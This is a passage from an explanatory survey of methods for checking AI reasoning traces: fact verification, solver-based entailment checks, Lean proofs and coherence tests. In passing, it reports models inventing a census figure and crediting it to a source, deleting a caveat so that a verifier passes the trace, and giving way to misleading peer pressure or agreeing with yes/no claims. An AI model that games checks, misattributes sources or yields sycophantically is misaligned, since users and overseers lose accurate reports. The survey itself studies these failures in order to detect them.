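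The researchers excluded traces that contained no facts or had facts the verifier could not confirm or refute. On the SimpleQA-Verified question set, 41.4% of the traces with only true facts led to a right answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On the EntityQuestions set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Part of the gap arises because hard questions lead to more false facts and more wrong answers. A smaller gap remained when the researchers compared traces for the same question.

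They also estimated that using only traces whose recalled facts were all true would raise accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified from 27.9% to 31.3%. But using only traces that recalled facts, whether true or false, would raise it to 30.2%, so checking that the facts are true accounts for only about a third of the gain.

A right answer on a multiple-choice test is especially weak evidence that the model's premises are true. *ReasoningFlow* notes that a model can write down a molecule's structure incorrectly and still pick the right option, because there are so few to choose from.

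### SAFE: checking each step against supplied passages

*SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) checks facts while the model is still reasoning. It is for multi-hop questions, such as "Are both Missisa Lake and Lake Eden located in the same country?", which require linking facts from several documents. Each question comes with ten passages, some of them irrelevant, and only these passages count as evidence.

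A generator model writes one reasoning step. A separate verifier reads the question, the passages and the steps so far, and decides whether the passages support the new step. If they do, the generator continues. If not, the verifier returns an error type, a diagnosis and guidance, and the generator tries again.

Each step must state one triple, made up of two entities and the relation between them, such as (Lake Eden, located in, Alberta). Linked triples form a knowledge graph. A step passes only if the passages explicitly support both entities and the relation. Requiring a single triple also prevents the generator from putting a doubtful claim inside a longer sentence, where it could be missed.

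The verifier chooses from ten error types in four categories, and looks for procedural errors first:

| Category | Error types |
|---|---|
| Procedural | Continuing after reaching the answer; writing a step that does no work; going off topic; repeating an earlier step |
| Attribution | Using an entity or relation that is absent from the passages; skipping a necessary link; overlooking a fact in the passages; contradicting the passages |
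| Logical | Inferring a relation that does not follow from the established facts |
| Final answer | Giving an answer that the reasoning does not lead to |

The attribution category separates claims the passages contradict from claims they do not contain, so the generator gets different feedback for each.

In the lake example, the generator wrote that Lake Eden is in New York, citing Passage 1, which is about Eden, a community in New York State. Passage 10 places Lake Eden in Alberta, Canada. The generator found no error when it checked its own step. The separate verifier labelled the step contradictory, explained the mistake, and instructed the generator to use Passage 10.

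Kwon and colleagues built the verifier by training Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on about 11,500 examples of valid and faulty steps. They tested it with five generators on 3,000 questions from three collections. Average accuracy was 76.7% without verification, 75.2% when each generator checked its own steps, and 85.6% with SAFE. The guidance was the most useful part of the feedback. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy was 77.9% with the diagnosis alone and 85.4% with the guidance alone, the same as with both together.

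The gain was smaller for stronger generators. In a test with 100 questions from each collection, SAFE raised GPT-5.4 mini's score from 86.7% to 90.0% and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's from 85.0% to 88.0%.

The test questions suited the method because the researchers had filtered them beforehand. They had a language model search each question's passages for a chain of triples leading to the answer, and they removed questions for which it found none. This filter removed between 3% and 14% of the validation questions in each collection. Some of these were flawed, including one whose passages described a film director as Palestinian although the answer key said "Lebanon". But the filter also removed some valid questions, including one whose passages clearly led to the right answer, Karachi.

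The accuracy figures also count right final answers, not correct verdicts on individual steps. Procedural errors made up 64.1% of the errors the verifier detected, so part of the improvement may come from correcting procedure rather than false premises.

A further experiment shows the value of recognizing missing evidence. The researchers removed one necessary passage from each question and trained the verifier to write a search query when evidence was missing, rather than treat the unsupported step as false. The average accuracy of three generators rose from 44.9% with the incomplete passages to 85.8% after the passages that best matched the query were retrieved.

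### Asking the same model again

Chain-of-Verification uses no outside source. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, have one model do all the work:

1. It drafts an answer.
2. It writes questions that would test the facts in the draft.
3. It answers those questions.
4. It revises the draft in light of the answers.

For example, a model asked for politicians born in New York may include Hillary Clinton. When asked separately where Clinton was born, it answers Chicago and can then remove her name from the list.

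This works because models are often better at answering one narrow question than at getting every detail of a long answer right. Only about 17% of the names Llama 65B gave in such lists were correct, but it answered about 70% of the individual checking questions correctly.

Hiding the draft while the model answers the questions also helps, because a model that can see its earlier mistake tends to repeat it. The best version for biographies did this and then explicitly compared each answer with the draft. It raised the FActScore from 55.9% to 71.4%, while the average number of facts fell from 16.6 to 12.3. Open questions also worked better than yes/no questions. The researchers observed that ChatGPT tended to agree with the claim in a yes/no question, whether or not it was true.

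In Chain-of-Verification, the model uses the same learned knowledge to write its draft and to answer the questions that check it. If it has learned the wrong birthplace for someone, it may give that birthplace both times, even when the prompt for the second answer leaves out the first. The method is therefore closer to checking the model's consistency than to checking its claims against external facts.

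Dhuliawala and colleagues acknowledge that the model's knowledge limits the method, and suggest adding retrieval. Their results support this, since Chain-of-Verification outperformed Perplexity, which could search, on the more common facts but did worse on very rare ones.

### False premises in the question

A false premise can also come from the user. Suppose someone asks, "Why did Einstein win the Nobel Prize for relativity?" The prize committee singled out his work on the photoelectric effect, not relativity. A model that accepts the premise may invent a reason, and a verifier that treats the question as a trusted source will accept the premise too.

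*Don't Let It Hallucinate* describes a way to catch false premises before the model answers. The system translates the question into a logical form that makes its premises explicit, retrieves sources to test each one, and adds the results to the model's prompt. The model can then correct a false premise instead of answering as if it were true.

Not every untrue statement in a question needs correcting. In a school problem about a train that leaves at 14:40, or a question that begins "Suppose Einstein had won the Nobel Prize for relativity", the premise is a condition the user has chosen. The verifier should check that the reasoning is consistent with the premise, not whether the premise is true. If the user's intention is unclear, the model can state its assumption in the answer.

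### Choosing a tool

Some claims are better checked with tools other than search. A Python program is more reliable than a web page for evaluating a formula, and a solver can test whether logical statements are compatible. *VerifiAgent* (Han, Buntine and Shareghi, 2025) lets a language model choose among these tools.

The system first lists the known conditions and the goal, divides the solution into steps, and checks whether the solution is complete. It then works on the problem using a Python interpreter, a search engine, a solver or some combination, and checks after each result whether another tool is needed. It compares its findings with the original solution and returns "correct" or "incorrect". If the solution is incorrect, it also gives a reason and a suggested correction.

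When GPT-4o both solved the problems and checked the solutions, VerifiAgent correctly judged 85% of solutions on the mathematics collection MATH, compared with 82% for the best of three methods without tools. On StrategyQA, a set of commonsense questions, the figures were 84% and 79%. VerifiAgent did much worse on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from different Wikipedia articles, correctly judging only 61% of solutions. It accepted 92% of the correct solutions there, but 44% of the solutions it accepted were wrong.

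Because the system compares its own result with the solution, it may miss a false premise that does not affect the answer. A tool also processes only the query it receives. If a trace uses last year's ticket price, a calculator can confirm the multiplication but not the price, which needs a separate check against a current source.

### How fact-checking fails

**The source is wrong, outdated or about something else.** The Lake Eden mistake came from a genuine passage about a different place. Kwon and colleagues found a similar confusion in the benchmark data, where the answer to a question about the painter Lorenzo Costa the Elder was based on the life of Lorenzo Costa the Younger. Consulting several sources helps only if they are independent, since many web pages can copy the same error. For facts that change, such as prices and opening hours, the verifier also needs the source's date.

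**The verifier relies on its memory instead of the document.** One of the questions for SAFE asked for the 1900 population of the second-largest city in Arizona, a musician's home state. The passages identified the city as Tucson and gave its population as 7,531. In the version without a separate verifier, the generator wrongly substituted Phoenix and accepted the substitution when checking its own work. It then failed to find Phoenix's population in the passages and generated an instruction to use external sources. Its final answer was 10,611, which it attributed to the US Census Bureau although no passage contained that figure.

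One safeguard is to require the verifier to quote the words that support its verdict, so that a program can check that they appear in the document. This catches invented quotations, but a real quotation may still fail to support the claim.

Sometimes no available source covers a claim, perhaps because the information is private, too recent or unrecorded. Huang and colleagues note that their verifier can search the scientific literature but cannot run a new experiment when the literature doesn't have the answer.

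Models make more mistakes about obscure subjects, and there is less material to check their claims against. In the biographies that Min and colleagues studied, ChatGPT scored 80% for the best-known people and 16% for the most obscure. If repeated searches find nothing, the verifier should mark the claim "no evidence found" and list where it looked, so that someone with access to other sources can continue the search.

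## Checking that each step follows from the ones before

A grounding check might confirm that the box office has sold 185 tickets and that 60 pupils are on their way, but it can't show that those facts leave five people without a seat. That requires a necessity check, which treats the premises as given and tests whether the conclusion must be true.

### Entailed, contradicted or merely consistent

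Suppose a trace has established that a shop opens at nine every weekday and that today is Tuesday. A new claim can relate to these premises in three ways:

- **Entailed:** if the premises are true, the claim must be true. An example is "The shop opens at nine today."
- **Contradicted:** if the premises are true, the claim must be false. An example is "The shop will stay shut all day."
- **Merely consistent:** the premises leave the question open. An example is "The shop closes at five today."

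A claim that is consistent with the earlier steps without following from them may well be true, but the trace has not shown it. Readers easily miss this gap because nothing in the trace conflicts with the claim.

A program can tell these cases apart by refutation. It adds the opposite of the conclusion to the premises and tests whether all of them can be true together. If they can't, the conclusion follows. In symbols, the premises p₁ to pₙ entail a conclusion q exactly when

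p₁ ∧ p₂ ∧ … ∧ pₙ ∧ ¬q is unsatisfiable.

Here ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and "unsatisfiable" means that no possible situation makes the whole statement true.

*FaithformBench* (2026), a benchmark for translating reasoning steps into logic, gives the example of inferring a > c from a > b and b > c. This step is valid because no three numbers satisfy both premises and the opposite of the conclusion, a ≤ c. If a trace instead inferred b > c from a > b and a > c, the step would be invalid, because a = 3, b = 1 and c = 2 make both premises true and the conclusion false. A counterexample like this also helps to explain why the step is invalid.

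Programs called solvers carry out this search. The systems described below use one called Z3, which handles arithmetic as well as logic. Two questions settle the verdict:

| Can the premises and the claim all be true? | Can the premises be true and the claim false? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Entailed |
| No | Yes | Contradicted |
| Yes | Yes | Merely consistent |
| No | No | The premises contradict each other |

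In the last row, the premises contradict each other and can never all be true, so adding the opposite of any conclusion still gives an impossible combination. A program that checked only the second question would therefore report that the premises entail everything. *FoVer* (Pei, Du and Jin, 2025) avoids this by first testing the premises on their own. A solver can also run out of time, which leaves the step unverified.

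### How VeriCoT checks a trace

Solvers read formulas, not English, so a language model has to translate each step first. Researchers call this autoformalization. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, combine it with refutation and a search for unstated premises. Their system takes each step of a finished trace through five stages:

1. **Translation.** A model turns the step into a formula, reusing the vocabulary of earlier steps. If it lacks a term, such as "age in a given year", it defines one and tries again, up to three times. If it still fails, the step is "untranslatable".
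2. **Contradiction test.** Z3 checks whether the formula conflicts with the statements established so far.
3. **Entailment test.** If those statements entail the formula, the step passes and joins them.
4. **Premise search.** If the formula is merely consistent, a model proposes extra premises from the question, a source document or common sense. VeriCoT discards any that conflict with the established statements, then repeats the entailment test with the rest. If the step still doesn't follow, it is "ungrounded".
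5. **Review.** In an optional last stage, a model acting as judge decides whether the source supports each premise drawn from it, and whether each commonsense premise is acceptable.

A reasoning trace is valid if a single consistent set of premises entails every step. *LogicTrack* (2026) runs similar solver checks while the model is still writing.

Feng and colleagues illustrate the method by asking whether Charlie qualifies for benefits in 2023. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent, Bob. According to the source document, a child qualifies if they are under 21 and live with their parent.

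| Step in the trace | Premise that VeriCoT adds | Why the step follows |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. | The same facts, from the question | They are identical. |
| Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. | A person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year (common sense). | 2023 − 2005 = 18 |
| A child who is 18 or younger and lives with a parent qualifies. | A child who is under 21 and lives with a parent qualifies (document). | Anyone aged 18 or younger is under 21. |
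| Charlie qualifies. | None | The earlier steps entail it. |

The third step misstates the document's rule, but it still passes because the real rule is more generous.

Feng and colleagues also write that if the second step had been "Charlie is at most 15", VeriCoT would have found a contradiction. The formulas they print don't support this. The commonsense premise only sets an upper limit of 18, so Charlie could be 12 or 17. "At most 15" is consistent with the premises but doesn't follow from them, so VeriCoT should report it as ungrounded unless it finds another premise. A contradiction would require a lower limit too, such as "a person's age is at least the current year minus their birth year, minus one", which would make Charlie at least 17.

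The step fails either way, but as in fact-checking, the distinction matters because an ungrounded step may only need more evidence.

### What a pass shows

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on artificial logic puzzles (ProofWriter), biomedical questions with research abstracts (BioASQ), and questions about tax law (SARA). The last column below follows from the other three.

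| Question set | Traces that passed | Right answers among passing traces (precision) | Right answers overall (task accuracy) | Right answers among failing traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% | 61% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% | 80% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% | 79% |

Most traces in each of the three datasets failed. On ProofWriter, a pass was good evidence that the answer was right. On BioASQ, passing traces led to the right answer only about four percentage points more often than failing ones, so the verdict gave little information about whether an answer was right.

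Precision here counts right answers, not valid steps, and none of these figures compares VeriCoT's verdicts with human judgements of the steps.

The printed examples of failures show what VeriCoT catches. In one BioASQ trace, the model stated that certain pores in cell membranes let through molecules of up to 1,000 daltons, then concluded that large therapeutic molecules could pass. VeriCoT added the premise that such molecules weigh more than 1,000 daltons and found the contradiction, which a reader could easily have missed.

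A reasoning trace for a ProofWriter puzzle contained the statement that the mouse eats the tiger and the remark that "no other eating relationships exist". VeriCoT classified the remark as ungrounded and rejected the trace, although the argument was complete without it and the answer was right. Taken literally, the remark is false, because the rabbit also eats the dog in the puzzle. VeriCoT did not report a contradiction because that fact was not among the premises it had collected, and a contradiction test can only find conflicts with statements that the system has already translated.

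The SARA example failed because the trace included the statement that "there might be jurisdictional implications", and VeriCoT could not translate a statement of possibility. The model then deleted the sentence, and the new trace passed. Nothing depended on the caveat here, but a model could also pass by deleting a caveat that matters.

Feng and colleagues call this kind of revision self-reflection. When the model was given the solver's findings and rewrote its failed traces, the pass rate rose to 60.1% on ProofWriter, 33.4% on BioASQ and 25.2% on SARA. Task accuracy changed little, falling by 1.7 percentage points on ProofWriter and rising by 0.6 on BioASQ and 1.4 on SARA. The revisions mainly made the reasoning easier to verify. Adding the judge's comments on the premises made little further difference.

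The researchers also trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on traces that had passed. Its accuracy on ProofWriter rose from 47.5% to 51.1%, whereas training on randomly chosen traces left it at 47.3%. On BioASQ, it rose from 77.4% to 79.7% with passing traces and to 78.5% with random ones. A second round of training taught the model to prefer passing traces to failing ones. This raised the pass rates by about four or five points but had little effect on accuracy.

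### Two meanings of "necessary"

In a necessity check, "necessary" means that the conclusion must follow from the premises. Researchers also call a premise necessary if the argument fails without it.

An entailment test checks whether the premises are enough to prove the conclusion, but it can't detect irrelevant premises, because adding a premise never stops a conclusion from following. For the mouse puzzle, VeriCoT's premises included the statement that the mouse and the tiger are different animals, which the argument never uses. Across the three question sets, the judge rated between 77.0% and 81.1% of the commonsense premises as necessary.

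A verifier can check whether an argument needs a premise by removing the premise and running the entailment test again. This requires care when a conclusion has two independent reasons. Suppose a museum closes on Mondays and on public holidays, and next Monday is a public holiday. The conclusion that the museum will be closed that day still follows if either rule is removed, but not if both are.

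*Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (2026) found unused premises in 32.2% of the arguments its system rewrote in logical form. It uses a solver to remove only the premises that are not used in any valid proof, so it would keep both of the museum's rules.

Removing unused premises helps with the grounding check. If one of them is false, a verifier that requires every premise to be true will reject an argument that works without it.

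### Can extra premises justify anything?

One objection to the premise search, raised earlier, is that a convenient enough premise can make almost any step valid. Suppose a trace contains the step "Charlie qualifies for benefits because he is tall." The verifier could add the premise "all tall people qualify" and accept the step.

Banning extra premises is not practical, because ordinary reasoning relies on too many unstated ones. When Feng and colleagues turned off the premise search, the pass rate fell to 3.3% on ProofWriter, 2.9% on BioASQ and 0.6% on SARA.

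VeriCoT's first safeguard is that a new premise must not contradict anything established so far. This protection is weak because a false premise can be consistent with everything in a short trace. Feng and colleagues give the example of "the sky is purple". The solver would accept this premise in Charlie's case because nothing in the trace mentions the sky.

FoVer also lets the model add common knowledge, but it raises an error if the model lists the conclusion itself as common knowledge or a definition. Pei and colleagues never saw a model do this in their experiments. The rule wouldn't stop a model from adding a premise such as "all tall people qualify", which assumes the conclusion less directly.

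VeriCoT's judge is more useful here because it can reject a premise as implausible. It rated between 83.9% and 93.0% of the commonsense premises acceptable, depending on the question set, with the lowest figure for tax law. The judge is itself a language model, so it may make the same factual mistakes as the model that proposed the premise.

The strongest reply is that, with the search, a pass means only that the conclusion follows from the listed premises, not that it is true. The premise "All tall people qualify" is much easier to challenge on the list than as an unstated assumption. This reply works only if someone then checks the list, ideally with the grounding checks described earlier.

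There is also some evidence that extra premises do more good than harm on ordinary text. Pei and colleagues tested FoVer on answers from REVEAL, a collection of model-written reasoning that people have labelled for logical correctness. When they let GPT-4o add common knowledge, FoVer's agreement with the human labels rose from 67.8% to 82.6% on one group of questions and from 87.5% to 91.8% on another, counting only arguments whose translations ran without errors. On ProofWriter, however, the additions caused more translations to fail, because the puzzles' made-up facts often conflict with common knowledge.

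### When the formula doesn't match the sentence

A solver's verdict can be correct for the formula but wrong for the original sentence, because the two may not mean the same thing. *Sequent-Prover* (2026), a paper on training models to write formulas for solvers, notes that a model may omit a premise, reverse the direction of an entailment, add inconsistent assumptions or encode a different problem. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that VeriCoT therefore cannot guarantee the original reasoning.

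**VERGE uses the solver only for suitable claims.** In *VERGE* (Singh, Cassel and colleagues, 2026), a model sorts claims into six types. Mathematical, logical and temporal claims go to the solver Z3. Commonsense, vague and probabilistic claims go to a panel of model judges, as do claims whose formulas fail to run.

In VERGE, a model translates each claim meant for the solver into a logical formula three times. Z3 then tests whether the three formulas are equivalent by looking for a situation in which one is true and another false. VERGE accepts a translation only if most of the three agree. It also translates the formula back into English and compares the result with the original claim.

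Singh and colleagues tested what happened when every claim went to the solver, or every claim to the judges. They used GPT-OSS-120B and measured final answers after the system had revised them. The table shows four of their six question sets:

| Question set | Claims sorted by type | All to the solver | All to model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 91.0% | 90.9% | 70.2% |
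| ProofWriter | 89.9% | 84.6% | 75.8% |
| AR-LSAT (law school admission test) | 91.7% | 87.4% | 84.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 30.5% | 15.2% | 13.2% |

Sorting the claims made almost no difference on the logic puzzles, where nearly every claim suits a solver. It doubled the score on Humanity's Last Exam, whose questions are much more varied. In a separate test of only 54 claims, the model that did the sorting sorted 94% correctly.

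The final answers don't show how much the solver contributed. The smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, wrote well-formed formulas only about 30% of the time, compared with over 90% for the larger model. Yet on FOLIO, a set of logic problems in everyday English, the smaller model scored 89.2% with VERGE and the larger one 84.7%.

VERGE can also pass an answer whose claims don't all follow. It gives an entailed claim 1 point and a merely consistent one 0.7, takes the average, and reduces it if the scores vary. An answer with nine entailed claims and one consistent claim gets about 0.88, above the 0.75 needed to pass.

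Agreement between the three translations is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the same model writes them all and may misread the sentence the same way each time. Singh and colleagues warn that the result could be a "verified hallucination", in which the solver correctly proves a statement that differs from the original sentence.

**Semantic Self-Verification tests the formula on concrete cases.** *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers* (Raza and Milic-Frayling, 2025) develops this method for puzzles. In one puzzle, technicians repair radios, televisions and VCRs, and Stacy does not repair any type of machine that Yolanda repairs. A model might wrongly translate this rule as "there is some type of machine that Stacy and Yolanda don't both repair".

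To catch such errors, the model writes one situation that the rule allows and one that it forbids. Here, Stacy could repair radios while Yolanda repairs televisions, but they could not both repair televisions. Z3 then checks whether the formula allows the first and excludes the second. The wrong formula fails because it lets both repair televisions as long as there is another type they don't share.

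The same method would have revealed the problem with Charlie's age. Someone born in 2005 can't be 12 in 2023, but VeriCoT's commonsense premise allows it.

With GPT-4, every test passed on about 50 of 230 law school admission questions (21.7%). GPT-4 answered all of these correctly, after the researchers fixed mistakes in the answer key, compared with 71.3% of the full set. In four other sets, the tests passed on between 25.0% and 75.2% of the questions, again with no wrong answers after corrections. This is a strong result, although 50 right answers are still compatible with an error rate of a few percent.

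A failed test usually indicated a bad translation. In a sample of failures, the formulas were wrong about three quarters of the time, and sometimes the test situation was wrong too. In 10% of the failures, only the test situation was wrong.

The tests missed some errors by the older GPT-3.5. It merged "Gary is nice" and "Gary is kind" into one statement, and neither test situation distinguished the two. In another puzzle, it translated "Fiona is quiet" as "Fiona is not quiet" in both the formula and the test, so the two agreed. More test cases would help with the first kind of error, but would help with the second only if the model didn't repeat its mistake.

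**FoVer makes the translation easier to inspect.** The model first explains in English which objects and relations it will use, then writes a short program for Z3 with a description beside each formula. It keeps the original claims, the definitions and the common knowledge it adds in separate lists. A person can compare each formula with its description and see which statements came from the text.

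Because people had labelled the logic of the REVEAL answers, Pei and colleagues could measure verdicts on the reasoning itself. They tested 120 answers from each of two groups:

| Method | MuSiQue | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o judges the reasoning directly | 55.0% | 79.2% |
| FoVer with GPT-4o, counting failed translations as wrong | 74.2% | 59.2% |
| FoVer with GPT-4o, only translations that ran | 91.8% | 82.6% |

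MuSiQue questions are about specific facts and clearly worded. StrategyQA questions are vaguer, with phrases such as "longer than every number discovered in Pi", and more than a quarter of their translations failed to run. FoVer did well when it produced a working translation, so it would be sensible to use it for those cases and a model judge for the others, much as VERGE does.

### Full proof checking in Lean

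The solvers in these systems handle only fairly simple logic. VERGE, for instance, can't formally check claims that need recursive definitions or general statements about every number. Mathematicians use proof assistants such as Lean for such arguments. A person or an AI system writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, so the proof assistant only has to check that every step obeys its rules, whereas a solver has to search for an answer.

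This makes it possible to verify arguments that nobody has understood. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with hundreds of other results. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, finding even slightly better approximations than a standard method gives is intractable. Aaronson reported the next day in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the proof came with a Lean certificate, but that people had understood almost none of the released proofs. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help.

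A proof that Lean accepts establishes its formal statement, even if the accompanying paper explains the proof badly. A person still has to check that the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant, which requires reading the statement and the definitions it uses, but not the proof.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, shows how easy it is to formalize a statement incorrectly. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A natural-looking Lean version replaces "positive whole numbers" with "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the formal statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, though nobody could prove it.

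*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives a subtler example, the statement "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." The empty set is compact, but it has no point at which a function could reach a maximum. A faithful translation therefore has to add the unstated condition that the set is not empty. In a pilot study of graduate-level mathematics, 19% of an AI system's translations changed the meaning.

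Statements that Lean accepts as well formed are therefore not always faithful. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, compared how often an AI agent's statements passed Lean's check with how often two model judges also found them faithful. The second rate was 29.5 percentage points lower. People reviewed the rejected statements and attributed 23.8 of those points to real translation errors.

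A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous than a false one, because Lean can accept its proof. Xena counted 290 OpenAI results with Lean code and found that in about 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. In one case, OpenAI claims to have proved a 1960 conjecture in algebra, but the main theorem in the Lean code is only a corollary from the paper.

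Reading the formal statement can also take a lot of work. The company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the meaning of the theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena knew of nobody who had carefully checked them all, and considered the proof itself the best evidence that they are right. A wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false, and so impossible to prove.

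Even when the statement is right, the formal proof may use a different argument from the written one. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's written proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up does not correspond to the Lean proof. An AI system that has to produce a proof Lean accepts can repair or replace a faulty step along the way.

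The Lean proof can be correct even if the reasoning trace contains an error. That matters to someone checking the trace, though not to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. To verify the trace, someone has to translate it step by step and check that each formal step means the same as the written one.

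## Checking that the reasoning agrees with itself and with other viewpoints

Many statements in a trace have no source to check them against and no exact translation into logic, but a coherence check can still compare them with other statements. Suppose a model gives an 80% probability that a bridge opened before 1900 and, when asked separately, a 40% probability that it did not. The two should add up to 100%, so at least one is wrong. The check can't show which one is wrong, whether both are, or by how much, and it can't establish when the bridge opened.

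A coherence check can compare several kinds of statement:

| What the check compares | Example of a disagreement | How agreement can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Steps of one trace | The bridge opened in 1895 and turned 100 in 2005. | Later steps may repeat an early mistake. |
| Rewordings of one question | The model answers "1895" to "When did the bridge open?" and "1905" to "When could people first cross it?" | The model may have learned the wrong date. |
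| Related questions | The bridge opened in 1895, but its designer was born in 1890. | All the answers may describe a different bridge with the same name. |
| Different models or assigned roles | One model answers "1895" and another "1905". | Both may have learned from the same faulty page. |

A solver can test the steps of one trace for contradictions. Comparing the trace with other attempts or viewpoints requires generating new answers. Assigning copies of one model different roles, such as engineer and historian, may vary their approach, but the copies still share everything the model has learned.

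### Maieutic prompting

Jung, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Maieutic Prompting*, developed a method for true/false questions that makes use of a model's contradictory explanations. The name refers to Socrates' way of questioning people to expose contradictions in their beliefs. The method works as follows:

1. The model explains why the claim might be true and why it might be false, three times each.
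2. For each explanation, the model judges both the explanation and its negation. If it accepts one and rejects the other, the explanation is "logically integral" and needs no further explanation.
3. Otherwise, the model explains why that explanation might be true and why it might be false, and judges the new explanations in the same way. The process stops after two levels and drops any branch that hasn't reached a logically integral statement.
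4. A weighted satisfiability solver labels every statement true or false. It looks for the labels that satisfy the most important constraints, measured by their total weight.

The weight of a statement E depends on how strongly the model prefers it to its negation:

weight = (p(E) − p(not E)) ÷ (p(E) + p(not E)),

where p is the probability that the model answers "true". The bridge claim gets (0.8 − 0.4) ÷ (0.8 + 0.4) ≈ 0.33. If the model had given the negation 20%, the weight would have been 0.6. The claim still counts as logically integral, because the model leans towards "true" for the claim and "false" for its negation. Only the lower weight reflects the mismatch.

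One of the paper's examples is the question of whether Captain Kirk is part of Star Wars. Suppose the model generates "Star Wars has a captain named Kirk" as a reason for yes, with a weight of 0.33, and "Kirk is a character in Star Trek" as a reason for no, with a weight of 0.9. Each link between a reason and its answer has a weight of 1. The solver can't satisfy all of these constraints, so it rejects the first reason, which loses the least weight, and the answer is no.

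Jung and colleagues tested the method with GPT-3 on three sets of commonsense and factual questions. The method answered 72.5%, 69.5% and 85.2% of them correctly, compared with 61.4%, 60.8% and 70.5% for self-consistency sampling. These gains may not carry over to current models, which are much more consistent than GPT-3. For example, GPT-3 accepted both "One is a number that comes before zero" and "One is a number that comes after zero". The method also can't correct a false statement that the model accepts with high confidence, because it gives such a statement a high weight.

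### Internal Coherence Maximization

A model can also look for coherence across thousands of claims at once. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) does this with Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which labels claims true or false without human labels. ICM looks for labels with two properties.

The first is mutual predictability. The method hides one label, shows the model all the others, and measures the probability the model assigns to the hidden one. Labels are easy to predict from one another when they follow a single concept the model has learned, such as correct arithmetic.

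The second is logical consistency. Two solutions to the same problem can't both be correct if their answers differ, and response A can't be better than response B if B is better than A. Without these rules, the method could make every label easy to predict by labeling everything true.

The score for a set of labels D is

U(D) = α × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims) − I(D),

where yᵢ is the label of claim xᵢ, I(D) counts conflicts between labels, and α sets the balance between the two parts.

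Trying every set of labels would take far too long, so the search starts with eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time. Suppose it has labelled "5 + 5 = 8" and "3 + 4 = 7" true, and now reaches "5 + 5 = 10". The two claims about 5 + 5 can't both be true, so the search compares the consistent options and picks the one with the highest score, which can mean correcting the earlier label. It keeps any change that raises the total score and, especially early on, some that lower it, to avoid getting stuck with a poor set of labels.

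Wen and colleagues used the method's labels to train models or to provide examples in prompts. On a set of common misconceptions and a set of school mathematics solutions, these labels worked as well as correct ones. The mathematics test is especially relevant here because its answer key was based on the intermediate steps as well as the final answer. On a third set, which asked which of two responses was more helpful and harmless, the method's labels worked better than labels from crowdworkers.

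ICM fails when the model has no reason to think of the intended concept. The researchers made pairs of poems and defined the better poem as the one that mentioned the sun, but didn't tell the model this. ICM did no better than chance. Its labels could be perfectly coherent and still follow some other idea of a good poem.

The same problem can arise with truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several methods that work without labels for the task, including a stand-in for ICM that takes less compute, but not ICM itself. When the task was to judge whether politicians' statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. When a prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two mathematics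 solutions, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Detecting such a failure requires some correct labels, which are missing from the tasks these methods are meant for.

### Consistent answers that change under pressure

A model that gives the same answer every time may still change it easily. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 995 questions that a Qwen3 model answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added misleading context, accuracy fell to 33.8%. For example, the model always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, until the context showed other AI agents agreeing on Jacob Palis.

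The researchers suspected that a model holds on to a fact better if it also knows related facts. They tested this with a score that combines the target question with m related ones, about eight on average:

score = p₀ × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m),

where p₀ is how often the model answers the target question correctly, and p₁ to pₘ are the same rates for the related questions.

The drops were smaller in the main experiments than in the first test. Under pressure from simulated peers, four models lost 11 to 19 percentage points on the 35% of questions with the highest scores, and 23 to 29 points on the 35% with the lowest. Knowledge of related facts therefore helped, but the models still often changed their answers to the highest-scoring questions.

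Calculating this score requires the right answers to all the questions, so it isn't purely a check of coherence. The experiment also included only target questions that the model had answered correctly, so it can't show whether a high score would distinguish true beliefs from false ones. Giving way to other people's views is sometimes right, since a model that never did so would ignore good corrections.

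### Comparing whole arguments

Two traces can reach the same answer for incompatible reasons. Revalor, Quer and colleagues (2026), in *GRAPHEVAL*, therefore compare the arguments as well as the answers. A model writes 20 traces for a question and notes which earlier steps each step depends on. A second model splits the steps into single facts, and a program turns each trace into a graph of facts and dependencies. The program then measures the distance between every two graphs, based on the meaning of their facts, their structure and their conclusions. The coherence score is

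coherence = 1 ÷ (1 + average distance).

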